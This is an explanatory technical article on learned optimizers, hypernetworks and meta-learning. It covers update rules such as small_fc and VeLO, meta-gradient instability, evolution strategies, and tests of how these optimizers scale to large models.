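# Learned optimizers and hypernetworks: models that train other models

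## What it means for one model to train another

Learned optimizers and hypernetworks are neural networks that do part of the work of training other neural networks. A learned optimizer replaces the formula that adjusts a network's weights step by step, while a hypernetwork outputs the weights directly. Both belong to meta-learning, the branch of machine learning in which researchers fit the learning procedure to data instead of writing it by hand. Below, "trainer" means the learned system that produces another model's weights or weight changes, either directly or by supplying inputs to the training run, and "trained model" means the model that ends up with those weights.

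### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training searches for good values of those numbers. It needs a loss, which is a score of how wrong the network's outputs are on some examples, and a way of lowering that score. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Backpropagation, a standard algorithm, computes the gradient for all weights in one backward sweep through the network. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

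θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇f(θₜ)

Here θ stands for the weights, f for the loss, ∇f for its gradient, and α for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size.

A network with one weight, w = 2, multiplies its input by w. Its only training example has input 3 and correct answer 9. The network outputs 6, so the loss (the squared error) is 9 and its gradient is −18. With a learning rate of 0.01, w moves to 2.18, the output becomes 6.54 and the loss falls to about 6.05. Further steps bring w towards 3, where the loss is zero.

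Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), refines this procedure. The *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still lists it among the most common optimizers in deep learning. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient. Both start at zero, so Adam scales them up during the early steps to compensate. Each step subtracts the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. In the example, the first step has a corrected average of −18 and a corrected squared average of 324, whose root is 18, so the ratio is −1 and w increases by the learning rate. At Adam's default of 0.001, w goes from 2 to 2.001.

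The division scales the step separately for each parameter, so a second weight with a gradient of −0.018, a thousand times smaller, would also move by 0.001. The first average supplies momentum, which damps noise. If the next batch gave a gradient of +18, plain gradient descent would undo its whole previous step of 0.18. With Adam, the two gradients would nearly cancel, and w would move back by only about 0.00005.

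Adam is an update rule, a function that turns gradients and stored statistics into weight changes. People designed the whole rule, and users normally adjust only a few settings.

Training also doesn't have to change every weight. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze a language model's weight matrix W₀ and trained only an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. These two matrices form a LoRA adapter, and their width is its rank. A rank-2 adapter for a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, the size found in GPT-3, holds 49,152 numbers, compared with about 151 million in the full matrix. In one configuration for GPT-3, the checkpoint (the saved copy of the weights) for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and on the models they tested, quality matched or beat full retraining. A network that outputs weights for a language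 model has a much easier task if it outputs an adapter.

### The inner and the outer loop

Someone who wants a better update rule than Adam can try out different formulas, or replace the formula with an adjustable function and train that function. The second approach nests one training loop inside another. The inner loop uses the function to train a model, and the outer loop trains the function across many such runs.

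Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, write this as an optimization with another optimization inside it:

ω* = the ω that minimizes Σᵢ L_meta(θᵢ*(ω)), where θᵢ*(ω) = the θ that minimizes L_task(θ, ω) on task i

The symbol ω stands for everything the outer loop can adjust about how the inner loop learns. For each task i, the inner loop holds ω fixed while it finds weights θ on the training data. The outer loop then scores the resulting model, usually on data held back from the inner loop, and changes ω so that later models score better. This outer process is called meta-training, and the score it improves, L_meta, is the meta-objective. L_meta might measure final error, learning speed or robustness.

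A trainer can overfit to its meta-training tasks, doing well on them but badly on others. Hospedales and colleagues describe this as relatively common when there are few source tasks. Meta-generalization is how well a trainer works on unfamiliar models, data and run lengths.

### What a trainer supplies

Learned trainers differ most usefully in which ingredient of training they provide.

Some models train another model by supplying its update rule. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) replaced the hand-written step with θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + gₜ(∇f(θₜ), φ), where g is a small neural network with weights φ. This network takes in the gradient and outputs a change to θ, but no person has specified how the two are related.

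Other models supply the training objective, or loss. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. In Learned Policy Optimisation, a network computes the part of the loss that penalizes large changes in the model's behaviour. An ordinary optimizer then lowers the loss.

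A trainer can also generate another model's weights directly. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides such weight generators into hypernetworks and generative models, including diffusion models, which are best known for producing images. In an early example, *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) used a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters to turn four numbers into the 12,544 weights of one layer in a digit classifier. The classifier reached 99.24% accuracy, against 99.28% with conventional training. Because the two networks were trained together on a single task, this was closer to compression than to a trainer that can generate weights for new models on request.

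The last ingredient is the training data, and distillation is the standard case. A student model trains to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used the teacher's full list of probabilities as the student's target, because a teacher that gives a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 conveys something that the bare label "2" leaves out. Such tiny probabilities barely affect the loss, so both models compute theirs at a raised "temperature" T:

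qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the z's are the network's raw scores for each class. A higher T flattens the distribution and makes the small values count.

On handwritten digits, the large teacher network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained the usual way and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's outputs. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training data, so it could learn about threes only from the teacher's outputs for other digits. It still recognized most of the test set's 1,010 threes, missing 133, or 14 after a correction to one output bias. The researchers chose the size of that correction by its effect on test performance, so 14 somewhat understates the error.

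### Borderline cases

For one model to count as training another, the trainer should itself have been trained, and its outputs should shape weights that the other model keeps. An outer loop is neither necessary nor sufficient, as several awkward cases show.

Using Adam with a tuned learning rate does not count as one model training another. Trying out learning rates and keeping the best is, loosely, an outer loop, and Hospedales and colleagues concede that a broad definition of meta-learning would include it, though they exclude random search and include learning rates adjusted by gradients. *Gradient Descent* (Chandra, Meijer and colleagues, 2019) extends the gradient-based approach by using gradient descent to set the learning rate, a further level of gradient descent to set the learning rate of that process, and so on. This is meta-learning without a second model, since it only adjusts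 a few numbers in a formula that people wrote. The distinction is a matter of degree, because a learned optimizer is also a formula with numbers in it, but it has thousands of them, and they determine the form of the update rule rather than only its scale.

A learned starting point falls outside too. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), by Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, has textbook inner and outer loops. The inner loop takes an ordinary gradient step on task i, θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ). The outer loop changes the starting weights θ so that the loss after that step, summed over tasks, goes down:

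θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

Finn and colleagues stress that their method still updates the network with the plain gradient and adds no parameters. It involves only one network, before and after the update.

Distillation counts as one model training another, although nobody meta-trained the teacher to teach and a hand-written optimizer computes every weight change in the student. It counts because, in the experiment that left 3s out of the student's training data, the student's behaviour on that digit can only have come from the teacher.

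A language-model agent that writes training code also counts as a model that trains another, for the same reason. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives such agents a raw language model to improve. They can write code, collect data and choose any method, but they must leave the test data and scoring alone and may not fine-tune a different model. The best agent in March 2026 averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had tuned to follow instructions. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ready-made tools for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation, with ten hours on one GPU, and GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.21 to 26.94.

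Agents have done better on narrow targets. In *PostTrainBench*, an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small model to score 89% on calling software functions, where the official version scored 67%. One of the agents compared in *TrainExplorer* (2026) trained a different model that also beat its official version on this skill, 92 to 84, but scored zero on competition mathematics, where the official version scored 26.67. These agents mostly supply data and settings, but nothing prevents them from also writing a new objective or update rule, so a single agent can span all the categories above.

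Learning from examples in a prompt comes closest to qualifying without doing so. A language model can pick up a task from a few demonstrations, and its stored weights do not change. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, set out why one might still call this training. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer stores a key vector k and a value vector v for every item it has read, and it compares a query q from the current item with all the stored keys. A function called softmax sharpens the comparison. Without the softmax, the layer's output can be regrouped:

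yₜ = Vₜ(Kₜᵀqₜ) = (VₜKₜᵀ)qₜ = Wₜqₜ, with Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The model's permanent weights determine how each new item in the prompt updates the matrix W, which behaves exactly like a set of weights. But W is discarded when the sequence ends, and there is no second model to keep it. Most language models in use also keep the softmax in attention, so the equivalence does not hold for them. The definition used here therefore excludes learning from the prompt, usually called in-context learning.

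### Three senses of replacing gradient descent

Claims that a learned system "replaces gradient descent" can mean quite different things.

In the mildest sense, one model trains another by replacing the update rule while still using gradients. The learned optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues replaces Adam but still needs backpropagation through the model being trained at every step. This is true however the optimizer is meta-trained. Goldie and colleagues meta-trained most of their neural-network rules with an evolutionary method, which makes random changes to the rule's weights and shifts towards those that score well, but the resulting optimizers still take gradients as input whenever they train a model. Learned objectives and distillation replace even less, since they alter the loss or the targets and leave gradient descent in place.

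In a stronger sense, one model trains another without gradient descent if it uses none when producing the other's weights, even though it was itself trained that way. Hospedales and colleagues illustrate this with a network that reads a small training set and outputs the weights of a linear regression in one pass. Fitting a new regression then takes no iterative optimization, because that work was done during meta-training, through many rounds of gradient descent on the network that outputs the weights. Hypernetworks trained by backpropagation also fit this description, so they avoid gradient descent only when they are used.

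In the full sense, one model trains another without using gradients at any point. Ha and colleagues cite HyperNEAT, in which evolution finds a small network that sets the weights of a much larger one, and a 2005 system by Faustino Gomez and Jürgen Schmidhuber that evolved a weight generator for a control problem. They note that most reported results with such evolutionary methods were small in scale, perhaps because the methods train slowly and need heuristics to be efficient.

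### Origins

Meta-learning first appeared in the literature in 1987, when Schmidhuber proposed networks that take in their own weights and predict updates to them. His 1991 paper, *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, described a slow network, trained by gradient descent, whose outputs change the weights of a fast one. The tests were tiny. In one, a system with three inputs and no hidden units learned within 300 time steps to remember which of two events had come last. The paper also gave a version in which the slow network outputs two short lists of numbers and multiplies them to get all the weight changes. LoRA adapters reduce the number of values needed in the same way. According to *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, no network before 1991 had learned by gradient descent to compute another's fast weight changes.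 In 2016, Ha and colleagues applied the idea to modern architectures under the name hypernetworks, which Irie and Gershman regard as a rebranding. Andrychowicz and colleagues published their learned optimizer the same year. It outperformed Adam and three other hand-made rules, each with a tuned learning rate, at training a small digit classifier of the type used in its meta-training. It still worked when the classifier was made wider or given another layer, but failed when the classifier's activation function was changed.

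## How a learned optimizer works and how it is trained

Andrychowicz and colleagues built their 2016 optimizer from a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one training step to the next. Later designs are often much simpler. *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) introduced small_fc, which has only 197 adjustable numbers and is still a standard baseline.

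### One update by small_fc

Like Adam, small_fc computes a separate change for every weight of the trained model. It first updates its running averages. For each weight, it keeps three averages of the gradient, which decay at different rates, and one of the squared gradient. It also averages squared gradients over the rows and columns of each weight matrix, as the hand-written optimizer AdaFactor does. These row and column averages take up little memory. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix holds a million weights but has only 2,000 rows and columns in total.

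small_fc assembles 39 input features for the weight from these statistics. They include its current value, its gradient, the running averages and various ratios between them. Eleven of the features indicate how far training has progressed. Each equals tanh(t/x), where t is the current step number and x ranges from 1 to 100,000. At step 1,000, the feature with x = 1 has levelled off at 1, while the one with x = 100,000 has only reached 0.01. These features let the optimizer make smaller updates late in a run, as people often arrange by hand. small_fc rescales all the other features so that their mean square over the weight matrix is 1. This keeps them in the same range whether the model's gradients are large or tiny.

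The features pass through two hidden layers of four units each, and two numbers come out, a direction d and a magnitude m. The weight then changes by

Δθ = λ₁ · d · exp(λ₂ · m), with θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − Δθ

λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.001, which keeps the steps small at the start of meta-training. The exponential is always positive, so m can lengthen or shorten the step but cannot reverse it. The 197 parameters consist of the network's 190 weights and biases and the decay rates of the seven running averages.

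Suppose a weight stands at 2 and its current gradient is −18. Its running average of gradients is −10, its running average of squares is 150, and both keep 90% of their old value at each step. The new averages are −10.8 and 167.4, and the first divided by the root of the second is −0.83. Adam would base its step on this ratio alone, but in small_fc the ratio is one input among 39. If the network outputs d = −1.5 and m = 200, then

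Δθ = 0.001 × (−1.5) × e^0.2 ≈ −0.00183

and the weight moves from 2 to 2.00183. A network that simply passed the ratio through as d, with m at zero, would behave much like Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. Meta-training can start from something of that kind and depart from it wherever a departure lowers the loss.

### One network for every weight

The same 197 numbers serve every weight in the trained model, and only the stored statistics differ from weight to weight. The network runs once per weight at each step, so a model with a billion weights needs a billion passes. If a network instead took in all the gradients of a 10,000-weight model at once, a single dense layer from gradients to updates would have 100 million connections, and it would fit only models of exactly that size. Andrychowicz and colleagues shared one small network across all weights to avoid both problems. They also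 point out that the result does not depend on the order in which the weights are listed.

Because all weights share one rule, the update for one weight can depend on other weights only through the rescaling and the row and column averages. The same rule must also suit every kind of layer. When Andrychowicz and colleagues trained an image classifier with both convolutional and fully connected layers, a single shared optimizer network was not enough, so they gave each type of layer its own.

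Metz and colleagues varied the hidden layers of small_fc from 2 units to 256. Even a very narrow network beat NAdamW, a variant of Adam that they tuned by trying 1,000 random configurations per task, and extra width brought diminishing gains. They meta-trained and tested each optimizer on the same small task, so the comparison shows how much a tiny rule can learn about one problem but gives little evidence of how it would perform on others.

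### The meta-objective

For an optimizer with adjustable numbers φ, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, state the usual meta-objective as

minimize over φ: E_τ∼D [ Σₙ₌₁ᴺ Lₙ(θₙ; φ, τ) ]

Here τ is a task, which consists of a model with its starting weights, a dataset and a loss. Tasks are drawn from the distribution D, N is the length of the inner training run, and θₙ is the model's weights after n optimizer updates. The formula sums the loss over every step of the run and averages the total over tasks.

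Summing the loss over the whole training run favors optimizers that reduce it quickly. If one optimizer produces losses of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4, and another produces 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3, the first has the better score (1.9 against 2.2) even though the second ends with a lower loss. Andrychowicz and colleagues accepted this because a meta-objective based only on the final loss would use information from just one step of each run. *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2017) averages the logarithm of the loss instead, so a fall from 0.01 to 0.001 counts as much as a fall from 1 to 0.1. This gives more weight to progress late in training. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018) uses the loss on held-back data. Its optimizer reached a better test loss than tuned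 hand-written rules on the kind of image classifier it targeted.

### Differentiating through a training run

The obvious way to improve φ is gradient descent. Backpropagation can calculate how the total loss depends on φ by treating an entire training run as one long calculation, in which the weights after each step feed into the next. Researchers call this unrolling the run. It uses a lot of memory, because backpropagation must store the intermediate states of the whole run, and it yields only one update of φ per run. Unrolling also has a worse problem, which can be seen in a model with a single weight.

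Let the loss be θ²/2, so that its gradient is θ, and let the optimizer have one adjustable number, the step size φ. Each update replaces θ with θ − φθ = (1 − φ)θ. After N steps,

θ_N = (1 − φ)^N θ₀ and L_N = (1 − φ)^(2N) θ₀²/2

The loss shrinks for any φ between 0 and 2. At φ = 2.1, every step multiplies θ by −1.1, so over 100 steps the loss grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 1.9 × 10⁸. The meta-gradient, the derivative of the final loss with respect to φ, is −2N(1 − φ)^(2N−1) θ₀²/2 after N steps. With θ₀ = 1 and N = 100, it is about 8 × 10⁻⁸ at φ = 1.9 and 1.7 × 10¹⁰ at φ = 2.1. These two similar step sizes give meta-gradients 17 orders of magnitude apart, so no single learning rate for the outer loop could suit both.

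Metz and colleagues derived the general form of this in 2018. For a learned step size φ, the meta-gradient contains a product of factors (I − φH), one for each step of the run, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the example, H is 1. If the factors stretch some direction at most steps, the product grows exponentially with the length of the run.

Capping the meta-gradient's size would fix the one-weight example, because the meta-gradient there has the correct sign. In more complex cases, the sign is unreliable too. Metz and colleagues varied the optimizer's momentum on a loss with two valleys, (w − 4)(w − 3)w². A slight change could send the weight into the other valley, so the final loss jumped almost discontinuously. They also trained a small neural network for 40 steps with Adam, using learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484. The runs began alike but ended with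 drastically different weights.

The same thing happens when the optimizer is a neural network. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) backpropagated through runs in which a learned optimizer trained a small digit classifier. The variance of the meta-gradient grew modestly with run length at some values of φ and exponentially at others. They picked this case from ten candidates to make the instability visible, and many random directions gave smooth surfaces. But they note that optimization generally drifts towards unstable regions.

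A common workaround, according to *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), is to cut the run into short segments and backpropagate only within each one. Andrychowicz and colleagues used 20-step segments of 100-step runs, and they left out second derivatives to save computation. Truncating the run this way limits the explosion, but it biases the meta-gradient by leaving out any effect that φ has beyond the end of a segment. In 2018 experiments, Metz and colleagues meta-trained Adam's learning rate on digit classification, starting from 0.001, which was close to the best value. With very short segments, the learning rate fell and the results got worse because the summed truncated gradients tended to point in the opposite direction from the true gradient.

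### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) estimate the meta-gradient without any backpropagation through the run. ES adds a small random change ε to φ, trains a model with the altered optimizer and records the loss. In the paired version it does this twice for every ε, once adding the change and once subtracting it:

g = 1/(2σ²P) · Σᵢ εᵢ [L(φ + εᵢ) − L(φ − εᵢ)]

P is the number of pairs and σ is the standard deviation of the random changes. If φ is a single number, σ and ε are both 0.01, and the two losses are 0.8 and 1.0, the estimate is 0.01 × (−0.2) / 0.0002 = −10. The negative slope means φ should increase. For small_fc, ε is a list of 197 changes. One pair shows only whether that combination of changes helped, so the estimate has to average over many pairs.

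ES estimates the slope of a smoothed meta-objective, in which the score at φ is an average over nearby values of φ. Ripples much narrower than the range of those values average out. Exact derivatives become enormous on the side of a steep ripple, but ES uses only the losses themselves, and the slope of the smoothed objective stays bounded if the losses do. When Metz and colleagues compared ES with backpropagation in 2018, the variance of the backpropagation estimate began about five orders of magnitude lower than that of the ES estimate and ended about twenty orders higher. They combined the two estimates, giving more weight to whichever was less noisy at the time.

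ES works less well as the number of adjustable parameters rises, which favours very small optimizers. It also needs two complete training runs for every pair. Truncated ES saves time by updating φ after each short segment of K steps. Both members of a pair start the segment from the same model, so comparing them does not measure how φ shaped the model in earlier segments. Truncated ES therefore has the same bias as truncated backpropagation.

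### Persistent Evolution Strategies

Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, removed this bias with two changes. In Persistent Evolution Strategies (PES), each member of a pair keeps its own model from one segment to the next. Each pair also keeps a running total ξ of all the random changes it has received since the run began. The estimate after segment k is

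gₖ = 1/(2σ²P) · Σᵢ Σₙ ξₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ [Lₙ(φ + εₖ⁽ⁱ⁾) − Lₙ(φ − εₖ⁽ⁱ⁾)], where ξₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ = ε₁⁽ⁱ⁾ + … + εₖ⁽ⁱ⁾

and n runs over the steps within the segment. If a pair drew a change of 0.010 in the first segment and −0.004 in the second, PES multiplies the second segment's difference in loss by 0.006.

We can see why the total belongs there by giving each segment its own copy of φ. The true gradient is the sum of the gradients for these copies. ES would estimate the gradient for each copy by multiplying the loss by the change to that copy, so it would estimate the sum by multiplying the loss by the sum of the changes. A change in a later segment cannot affect an earlier loss, so the sum stops at the current segment.

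Vicol and colleagues proved that PES gives an unbiased estimate of the smoothed objective's gradient, and also of the original objective's gradient when the loss is quadratic. The proof assumes that φ stays fixed during the run, but in practice φ changes after every segment, so older versions of the optimizer partly produced the current model. The outer loop has to update φ in small steps to keep the resulting error small. The estimates can also become noisier as the number of segments grows.

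In a test problem with one adjustable number, short segments give a gradient of the wrong sign. Truncated backpropagation failed with segments of 1 and 10 steps and needed segments of about 100 steps to move in the right direction. PES, with 1,000 samples to suppress noise, nearly matched the exact gradient. When used to meta-train a small learned optimizer on 1,000-step runs in four-step segments, PES reached lower losses than truncated ES and gave more consistent results from different starting points.

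Metz and colleagues meta-trained small_fc with PES, splitting each 2,000-step run into 20-step segments. This allows 100 updates of φ in the time full ES would need for one. They applied the updates with Adam, a hand-written optimizer. Each experiment took two to four days on a handful of Google's TPU chips. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained a small per-weight network with PES in 4.5 GPU-hours.

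### Short-horizon bias

PES corrects for cutting a run into segments, but meta-training runs are usually far shorter than the runs the optimizer is meant for. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed that a short run favours step sizes that are too small, even when the meta-gradient is exact.

Their explanation assumes a loss that is steep in some directions and flat in others, with noisy gradients. Suppose one direction has curvature 1 and another has curvature 0.01. The error in the flat direction shrinks by 1% per step at a learning rate of 1, and by 0.1% at a learning rate of 0.1. But the lower rate eventually reduces the variance that noise causes in the steep direction to about a nineteenth of what it is at the higher rate. After 10 steps, 90% of the error in the flat direction remains at the higher rate and 99% at the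 lower one, so the reduction in variance can easily outweigh the slower progress. After 500 steps, less than 1% of the error remains at the higher rate and 61% at the lower. The best plan is to take large steps for most of the run and then reduce them, but a 10-step meta-objective does not measure the long-term benefit of doing so.

The bias arises only when gradients are noisy and curvature is uneven. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, choosing the best step size one step at a time was also best over the whole run if the gradients had no noise, or if all directions were equally steep and equally noisy. Neural network training has both noise and very uneven curvature. On standard image datasets, meta-optimization with a 100-step horizon chose learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude.

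The natural remedy is to train the learned optimizer on longer runs, but these take more compute and are more likely to become unstable, so researchers usually mix lengths. Moudgil and colleagues sampled run lengths between 100 and 2,000 steps on a logarithmic scale, which makes about half of the runs shorter than 450 steps. Huang and colleagues argue that starting each run from a fresh model makes the imbalance worse, because every run then includes the early steps, and meta-training continues on them even after the optimizer handles them well. Their method, ELO, starts some runs from a model saved later in training.

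Wichrowska and colleagues also varied the run length and occasionally used very long runs. On two large image classifiers, their optimizer did about as well as tuned hand-written rules for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps and then stopped making progress. Those classifiers were also far larger than anything in its meta-training, so run length may not have been the only cause.

### What the main designs take in and what they cost

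The main designs differ in the information they use to update each weight. The optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues takes in only the weight's gradient. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, with two layers of 20 units each, and it must learn which features of past gradients to remember.

Wichrowska and colleagues arranged recurrent networks in a hierarchy. A network with 10 units handles each weight, one with 20 units handles each weight matrix, and another with 20 units handles the whole model. The lower levels send averages of their states upwards, and the upper levels send signals back down, so a weight's update can depend on what is happening elsewhere in its layer or the model. The inputs also include gradient averages over several timescales, which the LSTM had to build up itself. The upper levels add very little memory. In a model with a million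 weights in 10 matrices, the bottom level stores 10 million state values and the other two store 220 between them.

Per-weight networks such as small_fc use fixed running averages instead of recurrent memory. Metz and colleagues also tried nn_adam, a controller that needs relatively little compute. It is an LSTM that takes summary statistics for each weight matrix as input and sets Adam's learning rate and three other settings. Adam's usual formula then updates the weights.

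| Optimizer | Inputs to a weight's update | Numbers stored per weight | Approximate multiplications per weight in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Its own gradient history | 2 | None |
| nn_adam (Metz and colleagues) | As Adam, with settings chosen per matrix | 2 | Almost none |
| LSTM (Andrychowicz and colleagues) | Its own gradient and recurrent memory | 80 | 5,000 |
| Hierarchy (Wichrowska and colleagues) | Gradient averages, plus signals from its matrix and the whole model | 10, plus gradient averages | Several hundred |
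| small_fc (Metz and colleagues) | 39 features, including row and column averages | 4, plus a little per row and column | 180 |

All of these optimizers receive a gradient that has been averaged over the examples in a batch, which loses information. Gradients of +1 and −1 average to zero, as do two gradients of zero, although in the first case the two examples would move the weight in opposite directions. In *GradMetaNet*, Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues (2025) gave an optimizer the separate gradients and proved that some estimates of curvature cannot be computed from the average alone. For a fully connected layer, each example's gradient is the product of two vectors, so the gradient of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix can be stored as 2,000 numbers per example instead of a million. Adding GradMetaNet to a learned optimizer let it reach Adam's best test loss in 4.63 times fewer steps on one small image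 task, and the best version needed 1.82 times fewer on a small language model. Gelberg and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

A learned optimizer can need fewer steps and still take more time overall, because each step takes longer. The time needed to run the optimizer depends on the number of weights, while the time needed to compute the gradient grows with the amount of data in the batch. Metz and colleagues timed small_fc on a transformer with 43 million weights and found that it added about 41 milliseconds per step at either of two batch sizes. A step therefore took 1.45 times as long as with plain gradient descent for the larger batch, and 2.39 times as long for the smaller. In their comparison of total training time, small_fc beat the hand-written optimizers on a convolutional image classifier, where gradients are slow to compute, but NAdamW won on a small fully connected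 network, where they are fast to compute.

Efficient code also makes a large difference. The software library *PyLO* (2025) includes custom GPU routines for small_fc and for VeLO, a larger hierarchical optimizer. On one model, these routines cut the time VeLO takes in each training step from 589 milliseconds to 113. On the largest GPT-2 model tested, with a batch size of 4, the ordinary version of VeLO ran out of memory. The custom version took 443 milliseconds, a quarter of its training step, and small_fc took 682 milliseconds, about a third of its training step.

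## Whether learned optimizers carry over to large models

Researchers have to meta-train learned optimizers on small models, because each meta-training update requires training many models at least part of the way. The optimizers are meant for much larger models, so their value depends on meta-generalization, which is how well they work in settings that differ from meta-training. Models may have more units per layer (width) or more layers (depth), training may take more steps (run length), and the kind of task may change, for example from classifying images to predicting text. Using a learned optimizer to train a large language model usually involves all four changes.

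### VeLO

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to close these gaps with *VeLO*, a learned optimizer they meta-trained on as many tasks as possible. Meta-training took four weeks on up to 4,000 chips, or about 4,000 TPU-months. The tasks combined randomly chosen architectures, datasets, losses and layer sizes, and included training image classifiers, small language models and other learned optimizers.

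VeLO contains a hypernetwork, an LSTM with 512 units that runs once per weight matrix. The LSTM takes in statistics of the weights and gradients, the current training loss and the fraction of the run completed, and it outputs the weights of a tiny network with two layers of four units. The tiny network then computes the update for each weight in the matrix, much as small_fc does. This saves computation because the larger LSTM doesn't have to run for every weight.

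Metz and colleagues used evolution strategies (ES) to minimize the meta-objective, which was the training loss at the last step of a complete run. An optimizer trained this way can let the loss stall or even rise midway if that makes the final loss lower. It also needs the total number of steps, which the user enters at the start.

Without any tuning, VeLO reduced the training loss faster than Adam with the best of 15 learning rates on all 83 small test tasks. On about half the tasks, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. A single run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 NAdamW configurations on more than 85% of the tasks. However, the test tasks resemble the meta-training tasks, and each model trains in under an hour on one chip.

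Metz and colleagues also found failures on most of the axes. VeLO fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters. It did worse than a carefully tuned Adam on an image model with 650 million parameters. In a single run on a language model with 8 billion, it was unstable and did worse at every step than an untuned AdaFactor, although it had four times as much data per step. Few of the meta-training tasks had as many as 25 million parameters. VeLO also deteriorated as runs approached 200,000 steps, the longest in its meta-training. Meta-training had left out reinforcement learning, where a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO walked less well than one trained with Adam under one algorithm, and only learned to stand still under another. When VeLO took over a partly trained model, the loss jumped, because all its meta-training runs had started from random weights.

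### Independent tests of VeLO

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, ran VeLO on four tasks from a benchmark by MLCommons, an engineering consortium: classifying images, reconstructing MRI scans, predicting ad clicks and predicting molecular properties. They compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings and disputed three of the original claims.

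Rezk and colleagues argued that VeLO does need tuning, because its results depend heavily on the number of steps entered at the start. With the full number, VeLO reached the training target in time on the molecule task but not on the advertising task. With 75% of that number, it reached the target in time on the advertising task but not on the molecule task. This is a fair objection to the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, but it does not put VeLO at a disadvantage to Adam and its variants, because the learning-rate schedules used for them also depend on a planned number of steps.

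VeLO did not consistently reach a lower loss than the other optimizers. After a fixed number of steps, it had the lowest training loss only on the molecule task and the lowest validation loss (the loss on data held back from training) only on image classification.

Adam reached the training target fastest on all four tasks, while VeLO reached it on only one with either setting. VeLO reached the validation target fastest on three of the four tasks with one setting or the other, even though the comparison used wall-clock time. Rezk and colleagues suggest that the tasks were prone to overfitting, which favored an optimizer that was less effective at lowering the training loss. That would make VeLO's success partly accidental, but people who train models usually care more about performance on new data.

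*PyLO*, the library with efficient code for learned optimizers, reports a later test of VeLO on larger models. VeLO trained a language model with 355 million parameters to a loss of 2.89, compared with 2.91 for a tuned Adam. On an image classifier with 86 million parameters, it reached about 78.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for Adam. These results suggest that VeLO is about as good as Adam below its size limit, well short of the fourfold speed-up on small tasks.

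### Matching the update to the width

More meta-training on large models would take an enormous amount of compute. In *μLO*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2024) instead changed the update formula so that its effect no longer grows with the model's width.

A unit in a layer with n inputs computes the sum Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ. At the start of training, the weights have random signs and a variance of 1/n, so the terms largely cancel and the sum is of order 1 at any width. The effects of weight updates tend to add up instead, because the gradient for wⱼ is proportional to xⱼ and the updates therefore tend to line up with the inputs. small_fc rescales its input features, which makes its typical update about the same size in narrow and wide networks. If each update is 0.001 and each input is about 1, a single step changes the sum by about 0.13 when n is 128, but by about 8.2 when n is 8,192, which is much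 larger than the original sum. The change passes to the next layers, and after some steps training diverges.

In μLO, the update for hidden layers is divided by the number of inputs:

Δw = (1/n) · λ₁ · d · exp(λ₂ · m)

Each of the n updates is now n times smaller, so together they change the sum by the same amount at every width. Meta-training on narrow networks can therefore find a step size that also suits wide ones. The method also adjusts the initial weights and the output layer. It adapts the maximal update parametrization (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed in 2021. Yang and colleagues later used μP to transfer Adam's learning rate from small models to large ones.

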